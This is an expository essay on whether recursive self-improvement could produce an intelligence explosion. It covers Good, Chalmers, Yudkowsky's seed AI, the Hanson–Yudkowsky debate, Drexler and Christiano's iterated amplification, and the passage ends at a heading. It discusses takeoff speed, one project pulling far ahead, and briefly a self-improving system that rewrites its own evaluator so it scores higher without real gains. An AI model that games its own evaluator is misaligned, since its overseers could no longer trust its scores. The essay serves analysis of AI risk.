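# Task decomposition and the plausibility of recursive self-improvement

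## What recursive self-improvement is and how its plausibility is judged

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help improve AI systems, and the improved systems help make further improvements. For example, an AI program might write code that trains the next program more efficiently, and that program, being more capable, might write even better training code. Such a process may speed up, continue steadily or die out. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI capability grow faster and faster for a sustained period. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast takeoff would be and how concentrated, meaning whether one project would pull far ahead of all others.

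Weak forms of the loop already exist. AI companies use AI to write much of their code, and engineers have long used computers to design computers. It is unclear whether the loop can sustain itself, and for how long, as AI takes over more of the work.

### Good's argument

The idea predates any machine that could have tried it. As Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, recounts, Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. Six years later Good gave the mechanism its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs as follows:

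1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better machines in turn, and so on.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", and he called it "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument depends mainly on machines repeatedly designing their successors, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he barely stated this. He came closest in his summary, where he remarked that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones.

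The fourth line also does not quite follow from the third, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that the first machine above human level can design a better machine than any that humans can design. Humans designed that first machine, so it can design a better machine than itself. Chalmers calls the creator AI₀, the first machine above human level AI₁, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is defined as a machine that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, and no disaster or deliberate ban stops the process, the series keeps rising by mathematical induction. With enough steps it reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least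 as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. It could also fail if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, improvement never stops, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. However, the thesis does not have to hold for ever. If a hundred steps of size δ are enough for superintelligence, it only has to hold for a hundred steps.

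Two gaps remain between Good's premises and an intelligence explosion. One is that "designing machines" covers many tasks. Somebody has to choose a question, write the code, keep thousands of chips running, read the results and decide whether to go on. Good's definition obscures this because it describes a machine that is better than everyone at all of these tasks. Real systems become good at some tasks well before others, and the remaining tasks are then bottlenecks, meaning that they limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other parts become. One possible bottleneck is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and when to give up on one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that can help with only some of the research process because they lack this skill.

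Chalmers saw part of this difficulty and restated the argument so that it doesn't rely on intelligence being a single thing. The new version requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that increases along with the ability to create systems with more of G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that increases when G does. Whether a particular H increases with G is a question of fact. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

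The other gap is between making one improvement and continuing to make them. A machine's success at one step is weak evidence that it will manage the next, since the easy improvements tend to come first. Each further improvement then tends to take more effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an explosion. They respond that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck weakens the loop.

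### What people now mean by the term

A note by two of that paper's authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts current uses of the term. According to the note, everyone agrees that recursive self-improvement involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but people disagree about how much feedback the term requires.

The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" covers any feedback. METR attributes this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately adopts an equally wide definition. It includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether systems edit their own files or build new systems, and whether the gains accelerate explosively or die out. This breadth is useful when the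 outcome is in dispute, because the definition doesn't assume one. But it also means that almost any technology qualifies, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

A stricter use of the term "recursive self-improvement" requires feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. METR counts the AI researcher Nathan Lambert among those who use it this way. He requires growth to be super-exponential, which means that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the contested term in their technical vocabulary and speak instead of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities while outside inputs, such as human labour and the computing power for training, stay fixed. The condition on inputs excludes acceleration that comes from companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips, which ends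 when the hiring and buying end. A tool that doubles every researcher's output but never improves would not qualify either, because it raises the pace of work only once.

Others reserve the term for full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, applies it to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. But Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Clark separating this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

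Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI system might build its successor without human help, but progress would slow if each improvement were smaller than the last. People might keep choosing research directions while AI makes the rest of the work so productive that progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the ability to automate research from its actual automation, since companies may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption even when AI matches human researchers at equal cost. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore not very informative unless the speaker says which of these things has happened.

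Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict mathematical sense, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Physical law presumably forbids that, as Chalmers grants, but growth could stop far short of infinity and still take AI far beyond human capability. Most of what the two sides disagree about requires only a looser sense of the term, in which growth keeps accelerating for a sustained period.

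One older meaning still causes confusion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to popularise the term, and he had something narrower in mind than automated research. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, described recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks. The improver and the thing it improves are the same system. He compared this to an investor who uses the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, and he expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to run away. On this meaning human history does not count. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, treats humanity's accumulation of knowledge as self-improvement of a kind that is not recursive, because it has left human brains as they were. (The same forum appears in METR's list under the loosest use, which gives some idea of the state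 of the vocabulary.)

In automated AI research, by contrast, an AI builds a successor. A present-day language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and neither its makers nor the model itself can read them the way a programmer reads a program. So an AI researcher, human or artificial, gathers data, changes the training procedure, trains a new model and tests it. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised much the same objection, arguing that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimised, with the mind itself in a mass of learned numbers. An AI could then still build a better next generation, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work.

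A program that edits itself can use the edit at once, whereas a successor must first be trained and tested. This delay adds to the generation time, which is the time from an improvement to its use in making the next one. Arguments from the older debate about a mind that understands its own workings may also fail for research that proceeds largely by trial and error.

### One trip round the loop

The loop has the same steps under any of these definitions. A person or an AI system proposes a change to an AI system or its development process, builds the changed version, tests it, keeps or drops the change based on its measured effect, and uses any kept changes in the next round. An improvement step is one such change.

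Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs a small test that resembles recursive self-improvement. Staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. The test stops short of recursion, which would require the faster code to help train a later Claude.

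*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model, or a person. In some loops a human reviews every change. In others an automatic score selects the changes and humans audit the outcome, and in a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. The survey also distinguishes bounded refinement, which uses a fixed outside evaluator, from an open-ended process that can rewrite the evaluator too. An open-ended system could in principle keep scoring higher without getting better at anything its makers wanted.

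Recursive self-improvement can change several parts of an AI system. The harness, the code around a language model that manages its tools, memory, search and checking, is often the quickest to change because an agent can edit it like any other program. A team can also change the training data or the training method, or adjust an existing model's weights by training it further. The chips can also be improved, and *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes faster processors, more processors, specialised processors and new kinds of electronic component. Generation time depends on which part changes, since an edit to the harness may take only minutes, while a large training run takes weeks or months and a new chip takes years.

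Gains also differ in how long they last. Chen and colleagues observe that when a model revises a draft answer, the improvement is lost when the episode ends. Changes a system makes to its weights during use may last for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Only a gain that lasts until the next round and helps with that round's work contributes to recursion.

### Dividing the loop and judging it

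Task decomposition means dividing work into smaller pieces that people or machines can do and check separately. For recursive self-improvement, the division can start from the improving mind, the problem it is trying to solve, or the laboratory's work.

Yudkowsky divided the mind into layers, separating what it knows from the algorithms with which it thinks, and asked how deep an improvement could reach. Another approach is to divide the problem into subgoals, which are intermediate aims that bring the main goal closer. The hope is that a system that cannot make a large advance in one step can make it in many easy ones. A third approach is to divide the laboratory's work into a list of jobs. Anthropic begins such a list with two broad categories, engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding what experiments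 to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

To judge plausibility from a list of jobs, researchers need to measure how much of each job AI can do, and how reliably. They then need to combine these measurements to estimate the effect on research as a whole. A laboratory that writes its code ten times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same chips. How much this slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

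Combining the parts gives a speed-up at one moment. It leads to a further speed-up only if the research ability added by each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next one. A loop might meet this condition on average and still stall, meaning that further steps add too little for the loop to sustain its own progress. For instance, a loop that moves by small changes may reach a design that only a large change would improve.

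## Dividing the mind that improves itself into parts

The oldest way to divide the self-improvement loop starts with how the program itself solves problems. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that broke problems into pieces by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks in a table for a method that usually removes that kind of difference. It then makes applying that method its subgoal, and repeats the process until no difference remains.

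One of its logic exercises was to get from "S, and not-P implies Q" to "Q or P, and S". The program first detects that S is on the wrong side of "and", so it swaps the two sides. Next it finds "implies" where the goal has "or", so it uses a rule of logic to rewrite "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". Now only the order of P and Q is wrong, and another swap finishes the proof.

The method works only as well as the table, and someone has to decide which kinds of difference the table lists. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, Newell and Simon (1959) proposed having the program do this too, by searching for useful sets of differences much as it searched for proofs. This may be the first specific proposal for a problem solver that improves its own methods.

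A program can also set subgoals about its own speed. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to do a job and its goal is 50. It times its parts and finds that looking things up in memory takes 60 seconds, comparing what it finds takes 30, and everything else takes 10. Lookup takes the longest, so the first subgoal is to make it faster. The program replaces a scan through a long list with an index, which cuts lookup to 15 seconds and the whole job to 55. Comparing now takes the longest, so the program starts saving the results of comparisons to reuse them, which cuts that part to 20 seconds and the job to 45.

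If the program also uses lookup and comparison when it searches for speed-ups, its next search will take less time. But a faster program that searches in the same way mostly finds the same ideas sooner. It needs some other kind of improvement to find ideas it would never have reached.

The example also assumes that the parts don't affect one another. If the new index takes up memory that the comparisons need, the comparisons might take 70 seconds instead of 30. The whole job would then take 95 seconds, even though the program had met its subgoal.

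### Parts that interact weakly

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described the kind of system in which such interference stays small. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

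Simon writes *r*ᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. In a square table of these rates, arranged room by room, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. As a result, each part, here a room, behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict the building's long-run temperatures.

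An AI with this structure could change one part, test it and keep the change without rechecking everything else each time. Its gains could then multiply. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts around 30 sublevels on which an AI might improve, and suggests that returns diminish logarithmically on each level but may multiply across levels. Thirty gains of 10 per cent multiply to a factor of about 17, if none undoes another.

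Simon notes that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, yet common in nature. He explains this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the piece a watchmaker is assembling falls apart. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one go, while Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts and then joins those. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. His estimate leaves out some of the time Hora spends on assemblies that succeed, and a full count gives about 2,000, which is still a large disadvantage for Tempus. Simon concludes that complex things have time to evolve if they are made of stable parts. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, later argued that nearly decomposable organisms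 also gain fitness much faster than others under ordinary mutation and selection.

Engineers cannot count on a system having weakly connected parts. When the designers of Intel's Merced processor sped up slow signals on the chip, many of their changes upset the timing elsewhere, and eventually a change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people. Even where weakly connected parts exist, a designer has to find the boundaries between them. An AI trying to improve its own mind piece by piece would have the same problem.

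### The seed AI and its layers

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes general intelligence as a system of specialised processes that depend on one another and are arranged in five levels. The lowest is code, which in an AI plays roughly the role that neurons play in a brain. Above it are the sensory modalities, such as vision. Concepts draw on sensory experience, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation links thoughts into longer chains of reasoning.

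The chapter also defines a seed AI as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on present-day language models, still returns to this definition. A seed AI need not begin as a capable researcher. Its programmers would help it develop until it could make improvements that led to further improvements, and it would then need their help less and less.

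*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists many advantages a self-improving AI would have over human researchers, including the ability to copy itself, edit its own code and add memory. Another is a sense designed for source code, which might let an AI perceive a flaw in a program as directly as people perceive a shape. Yudkowsky considered this idea somewhat important because human brains have no area that evolved for programming.

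Yudkowsky wrote the chapter in 2002. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a mailing list message, he said that many of his opinions had changed, but that he still thought the chapter was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

In 2008 Yudkowsky divided the mind differently, in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability through its own improvements. The new layers run from a single problem up to whatever process designed the mind.

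| Layer | In people | In a seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | A particular problem, such as building a bridge | A particular problem, such as writing a program |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | What the AI knows about programs |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of making discoveries, such as science | The AI's methods of investigation |
| Cognitive | The circuits of the brain | The algorithms with which the AI thinks |
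| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | Programmers at first, later the AI |

Human progress has so far changed only knowledge and metaknowledge. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate how much the brain's circuits contribute, because nobody can observe them at work by introspection. Chimpanzees show roughly what happens when the circuits differ, since no amount of human science helps them.

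He illustrates recursion with an AI that stores its memories using some algorithm X. Someone asks it to write a better algorithm than X. This is an ordinary programming problem for the AI, on the lowest layer of the table. But if it succeeds and installs the new algorithm in itself, it has done the work of the highest layer.

Yampolskiy's other terms cover looser kinds of progress. In a cascade, one development leads to another. A cycle is a cascade that can repeat because a later development helps the one that began it, as when computers help engineers design computers. An insight is new information that greatly increases the ability to find good solutions.

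Yudkowsky describes how strongly a cycle of improvement feeds itself using the number *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In a cycle of improvement, *k* is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* stays constant and below 1, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² + ..., which has a finite total of 1/(1 − *k*).

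One example is an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster, and which a programmer can run on its own code. A second run usually adds nothing, because the compiler may change only a program's speed, not what it computes. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation, so a faster version can try more of them. If the first run makes it 20 per cent faster (*k* = 0.2), the second brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8, and the total levels off at 25. Yampolskiy expects the gains to end even sooner, with perhaps 20 per cent from the first run, 3 per cent from the second and soon nothing.

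Recursion is not enough for an explosion, even on Yudkowsky's account. He thought EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb and then ran out of improvements, had recursion but lacked insight. He added a fifth item to his list, "magic", meaning methods that people cannot yet imagine, as Victorians could not have imagined nanotechnology. That is a fair reason to expect surprises, but it does not describe a mechanism, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular loop will have a *k* above 1.

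### The argument that the loop must flatline or explode

Because of these layers, Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out or to accelerate uncontrollably. LessWrong later reran his 1 December 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, with a summary that described progress on anything like a human scale as extremely unlikely.

If a fixed mind does research at a constant rate *m*, its output after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, which grows linearly. If the output is the mind's own ability, and ability sets the rate, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially. Real self-improvement would be more complicated, since some improvements are harder to find than others and some help more in finding the next one. Yudkowsky claims that these effects will not cancel out. If difficulty rises faster than ability, progress quickly dies away, and if ability rises faster, progress keeps accelerating.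 Slow, steady progress would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

The mathematics alone does not support the word "exactly". If returns diminish so that ability grows at a rate proportional to its square root, d*y*/d*t* = *m*√*y*, then ability starting from 1 reaches (1 + *mt*/2)² after time *t*. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so ability keeps growing but does not explode. Any power of *y* between 0 and 1 gives this kind of growth.

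A weaker version of the argument survives. Even a loop whose growth is slowing could go from human ability to far beyond it in a week or in a century, depending on *m*, and the speeds that would seem normal to people are a small part of that range. But this is a claim about the loop's speed, and in 2008 nobody had the measurements needed to estimate it.

The argument depends mainly on one premise, which Yudkowsky had stated almost ten years earlier in *Re: Intelligence, IE, and SI* (1999). He was answering someone who thought that self-improvement limits itself because, once a program has applied every known method, further progress requires scientific discovery, which is slow and erratic. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as anyone knew, this applied only to "a constant intelligence" that keeps examining the same problem. A mind that has become more intelligent may notice improvements it previously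 missed. For self-improvement to become explosive, though, the mind must keep noticing improvements faster than it uses them up. At the time, he called this an open issue.

Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, because fewer designs would beat the improved system and there may be more possible designs to search. Some limits also apply to every intelligence. For example, any method that sorts *n* items by comparing them in pairs needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. If the algorithms that matter for thinking are already near such limits, rewriting them gains little. However, evolution produced human brains without aiming at science, and it would be surprising if the first brains capable of science were also close to the best possible ones. This is a reason to expect room for improvement above human ability, but it does not show how hard each improvement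 would be.

The same disagreement appears in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list. One writer asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy, large improvements to its own design when economies and other growing systems had not. Another writer granted that there might be a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code, but expected a breakthrough after that, like the rise of the Cro-Magnons. The Cro-Magnons are a single precedent, and natural selection changed their brains, so their rise does not show what happens when a mind changes itself.

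### Hanson's economy of small improvements

Hanson doubted that a single small project could run the loop by itself and leave everyone else behind. He did not deny that tools help make better tools, or that growth might one day become much faster. One of his posts in the debate is about an explosion that starts with computer emulations of human brains.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps its improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Chains of aid can form circles, and short, strong circles can produce a burst of mutual improvement, but such bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world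 economy substantially.

Douglas Engelbart was a real counterpart to UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

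Hanson's explanation is that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Hanson thinks a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much. If AI ability is like this, no project owns most of the parts, and a project that cuts itself off from the rest of the economy loses access to most of the improvements.

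Hanson and Yudkowsky also worked out, partly together, what would let one competitor pull far ahead. A lead grows more easily when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins help with later ones, and when rivals learn little about one another's work. Shared standards and leaked information reduce the lead. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry spread far more evenly than the earliest form of life, which seems to have eliminated every alternative. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

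Yudkowsky wanted to add another factor to the list, recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. This is his main answer about Engelbart. A mouse might make its user 10 per cent better at some of the work of improving computers, but it doesn't change the user's brain, and people still have to do the rest of the work. Others can also copy the mouse, so its inventor captures only some of the benefit. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

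Hanson thought that 10 per cent was far too low an estimate of how much an office worker with modern tools improves on one from 1950. Yudkowsky replied that only improvement that can be reinvested in making better tools counts, and that most office work doesn't produce that kind. His reply is sound within its limits, but it also means that an AI system's general usefulness is little evidence of how strong its feedback loop is, which is a problem for enthusiasts as much as for sceptics. Hanson still wasn't sure that he understood the idea of recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should build on earlier successes more than teams of people with tools do.

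Yudkowsky also answered that fairly simple algorithms might be enough to beat the human brain. He did not believe it would take a huge library of components scattered over the economy, and he expected any modules a mind does have to work much better in one brain than as separate products of separate companies. He later cited the game of Go, in which programs went from never having beaten a professional to far beyond any human player in about two years, mostly because their designers improved and simplified the architecture. No program rewrote itself, so the case supports the idea of simple, powerful algorithms more than it supports recursive self-improvement. Computer Go also had little commercial competition. In a crowded industry, rivals are likely to find many of the smaller gains first, so each jump should be smaller.

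Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later described a future closer to Hanson's. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some services would develop others, so the collection could come to cover almost any task and improve quickly without any single agent that set out to improve itself. Drexler saw recursive improvement as the gradual automation of research and development across many systems and organisations.

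Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree, in effect, about whether intelligence is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact only weakly. If it is, separately built services lose little by being separate, and companies can trade and copy them. If the parts depend heavily on one another, a single integrated mind has an advantage that no collection of services can match. Language models fit neither man's view neatly. One network handles translation, programming and much else, which is less specialised than Drexler's picture suggests. But developers also use such networks as components, with separate copies writing, searching and checking, and several companies have built similar networks.

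### Minds that nobody designed

The 2008 division into layers assumes that a mind has distinct algorithms and can find them. Large neural networks fit neither assumption. Training selects their weights through a process that resembles search and does not favour separate modules with clear functions. An AI that inspected its own weights would not find a distinct memory algorithm X that it could replace. The LessWrong wiki had long warned that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for systems built for the purpose.

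Some critics conclude from this that self-improvement of the seed-AI kind largely does not apply to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind present-day AI. A network can still help to train a better successor, but each round may cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars, whereas a seed AI would only have to edit a file. Since rapid self-rewriting was the main reason to expect an AI to far surpass humans within hours or weeks, these critics think that people who now expect deep learning to produce the first human-level AI should also expect a slower takeoff. An AI might eventually learn to decipher and redesign its own weights, but the critics expect AI to have transformed or endangered the world before it is capable enough to do so.

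The objection is strong against the loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008 but much weaker against recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, because automated research does not require self-understanding. Human researchers have improved neural networks for years by trial and error. An AI that can work the same way need not know any more about its own weights than a biologist knows about her own neurons. It would still have to invent a system more capable than itself, and Yampolskiy regarded the question of whether any system can do that deliberately as the fundamental open problem.

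If AI does the same research as people, it should become good at improving AI at about the same time as it becomes good at other skilled work, earlier than at some jobs and later than at others. People would go on doing the parts that AI does badly, and progress would speed up over years as those parts became fewer. There may be no moment when progress suddenly stops needing people. On the older picture, that moment comes when AI systems have improved some parts of their design and run into diminishing returns, and then one innovation pushes *k* above 1. The way language models program fits the gradual picture better. They learned from human code, they use human tools, and so far they have not needed the special sense for source code that Yudkowsky imagined.

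Some people who side with Yudkowsky now grant that he may have conflated different thresholds, and they no longer base the case for a sudden takeoff on self-rewriting. They argue instead that general intelligence arrives all at once. Humans did not evolve separate brain modules for astronomy and chemistry, yet once they could do any science they could do all of them, and the modern sciences appeared within a few centuries. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might gain many abilities together, including the ability to do AI research, even if its weights remained unreadable. The historical claim is reasonable, but a few centuries is a long time in this debate, and the sciences developed in a large community that shared its results, much as Hanson would have predicted.

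Recursive self-improvement is therefore still possible if a model's weights are opaque, but the useful divisions are then in the process that produces the model rather than in the model itself. A laboratory can change its data, training method or harness separately, often with a small trial first, because people divided the work so that different teams could do it. These parts are only approximately separate. A training method that works best on one set of data may not suit another, and a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. An AI researcher, like a human one, sometimes has to train a large model to learn whether such changes help together, and it cannot shorten that wait by understanding itself better.

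## Dividing a hard problem into easier ones

A system might also become more capable without redesigning any of its parts. It could split each hard question into easier ones, have copies of itself answer them, and use the combined answers to train a better model. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a loop of this kind in 2016, more for safety than for speed. He wanted to define good behaviour for a very capable AI without writing down everything people value, and he hoped to do it by starting from a weak system that behaves well and improving it in small steps.

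### Amplification and training

Christiano calls the first half of the loop capability amplification. It uses a system A to build a better system, A⁺, usually by running A many times. In his account, A runs in a second, but A⁺ may take a whole day.

His example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A cannot answer this directly, but it can answer easier questions that lead to the answer. The two lowest questions in the tree below extend his example by one level.

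- Which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar?
  - How do people measure solubility? *By how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water.*
  - How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? *360 grams.*
  - How much table sugar dissolves in a litre of water? *2 kilograms.*
    - How much dissolves in 100 millilitres? *200 grams.*
    - How many times does 100 millilitres go into a litre? *Ten.*

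The copy that receives the question about sugar cannot answer it directly, so it asks two more copies, multiplies 200 grams by ten and reports 2 kilograms. The copy at the top compares the two amounts and answers that sugar is more than five times as soluble as salt. The questions given to the copies at the bottom do not mention this comparison.

Iterated amplification adds a training step:

1. Start with a weak model, A₀.
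2. Let copies of A₀ answer many questions by splitting them. A person may direct the splitting.
3. Train a new model, A₁, to give the combined answers directly, without the tree.
4. Split harder questions among copies of A₁, train A₂ on those answers, and repeat.

Suppose each combined answer takes ten calls to the current model, and training loses no quality. One call to A₁ then matches ten calls to A₀, one call to A₂ matches 100, and one call to A₃ matches 1,000. In practice, training does lose some quality, and a network of fixed size can't learn to reproduce an unlimited amount of computation.

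Christiano compares this with the Go program AlphaGo, which searched ahead through possible moves, trained its network to predict what the search found, and used the better network in its next search. MIRI, a research institute, published a critique by its co-founder Yudkowsky together with Christiano's replies. In the critique, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo also had an outside score, because somebody wins each game. Most hard questions have no such score. Yudkowsky imagined a different Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, and that trains only to imitate its own later states. If its play stops improving after a while, training cannot improve it further, and it has no outside measure of whether it is getting better.

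### Obstructions

Christiano also defined what it would mean for such a loop to get stuck. His definition divides all the systems that someone could build and run efficiently, such as all neural networks with ten layers, into a low group and a high group. The division is an obstruction if no system in the low group, once amplified, is at least as good as any system in the high group. In other words, an obstruction is a level of ability that the system can't pass, however much it splits up problems. A system is reachable if a chain of systems leads to it from the starting point, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. If any system is unreachable, an obstruction exists.

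In his artificial example, a person's brain encodes a random function *f* that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every sequence of binary digits. The only way to learn a value of *f* is to read the sequence to that person, at one digit per second. If amplification has a time limit of *N* seconds, nobody can finish reading out a sequence longer than *N* digits. Even if the copies pool everything they know about shorter sequences, they can't work out the value of *f* for any sequence of *N* + 1 digits. This matters if the values of *f* contain information about how to act effectively, rather than just noise, because a system without that information may lose to one that has it.

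A loop can stall because the next improvement would take more copies than anyone can afford, or because no number of copies would find it. Only the second case is an obstruction, though the two may look the same from outside. Cheaper computing can fix the first but not the second. Asking whether a self-improving system must stall is therefore the same as asking whether it faces an obstruction. The answer depends on the procedure, since a longer time limit or a new source of information can remove an obstruction. The result of a large training run is somewhat like a value of *f*, because the copies can't work it out by discussion unless they have a good theory that predicts it.

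### Workers who last one day

For his main example of a possible obstruction, Yudkowsky imagines workers who each exist for one day. They begin the day knowing arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the end of it. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor would explain it well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it in a design. No worker lives long enough to learn calculus, so the understanding would have to be spread across many workers without any one of them having it.

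Christiano had already raised much the same difficulty. He imagined people who didn't know calculus and had only one day each trying to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and he admitted that it sounded hard.

Yudkowsky grants that the workers could run a program that none of them understands. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. This would be a failure for Christiano's purposes, because the workers' good intentions would not influence what the program did. It might still be enough for recursive self-improvement, since the system would be capable even if nobody in it understood why, but somebody would have to write the program first.

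Christiano replied that they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and should look for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, then test them. He agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a serious limit, because he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

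One argument for his side is that a single person who thinks for a hundred years also proceeds in small steps, so small steps alone can't be the problem. But she remembers what she has understood, whereas the one-day workers must write it down in a form a newcomer can absorb quickly. Training may partly solve this, since a concept that took a whole tree of workers to reach in one round could become part of a single model's knowledge in the next, though some tree still has to reach it first. Today's language models also start out knowing far more than arithmetic, so Yudkowsky's example now applies mainly to ideas missing from their training data.

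### Ought's tests with people

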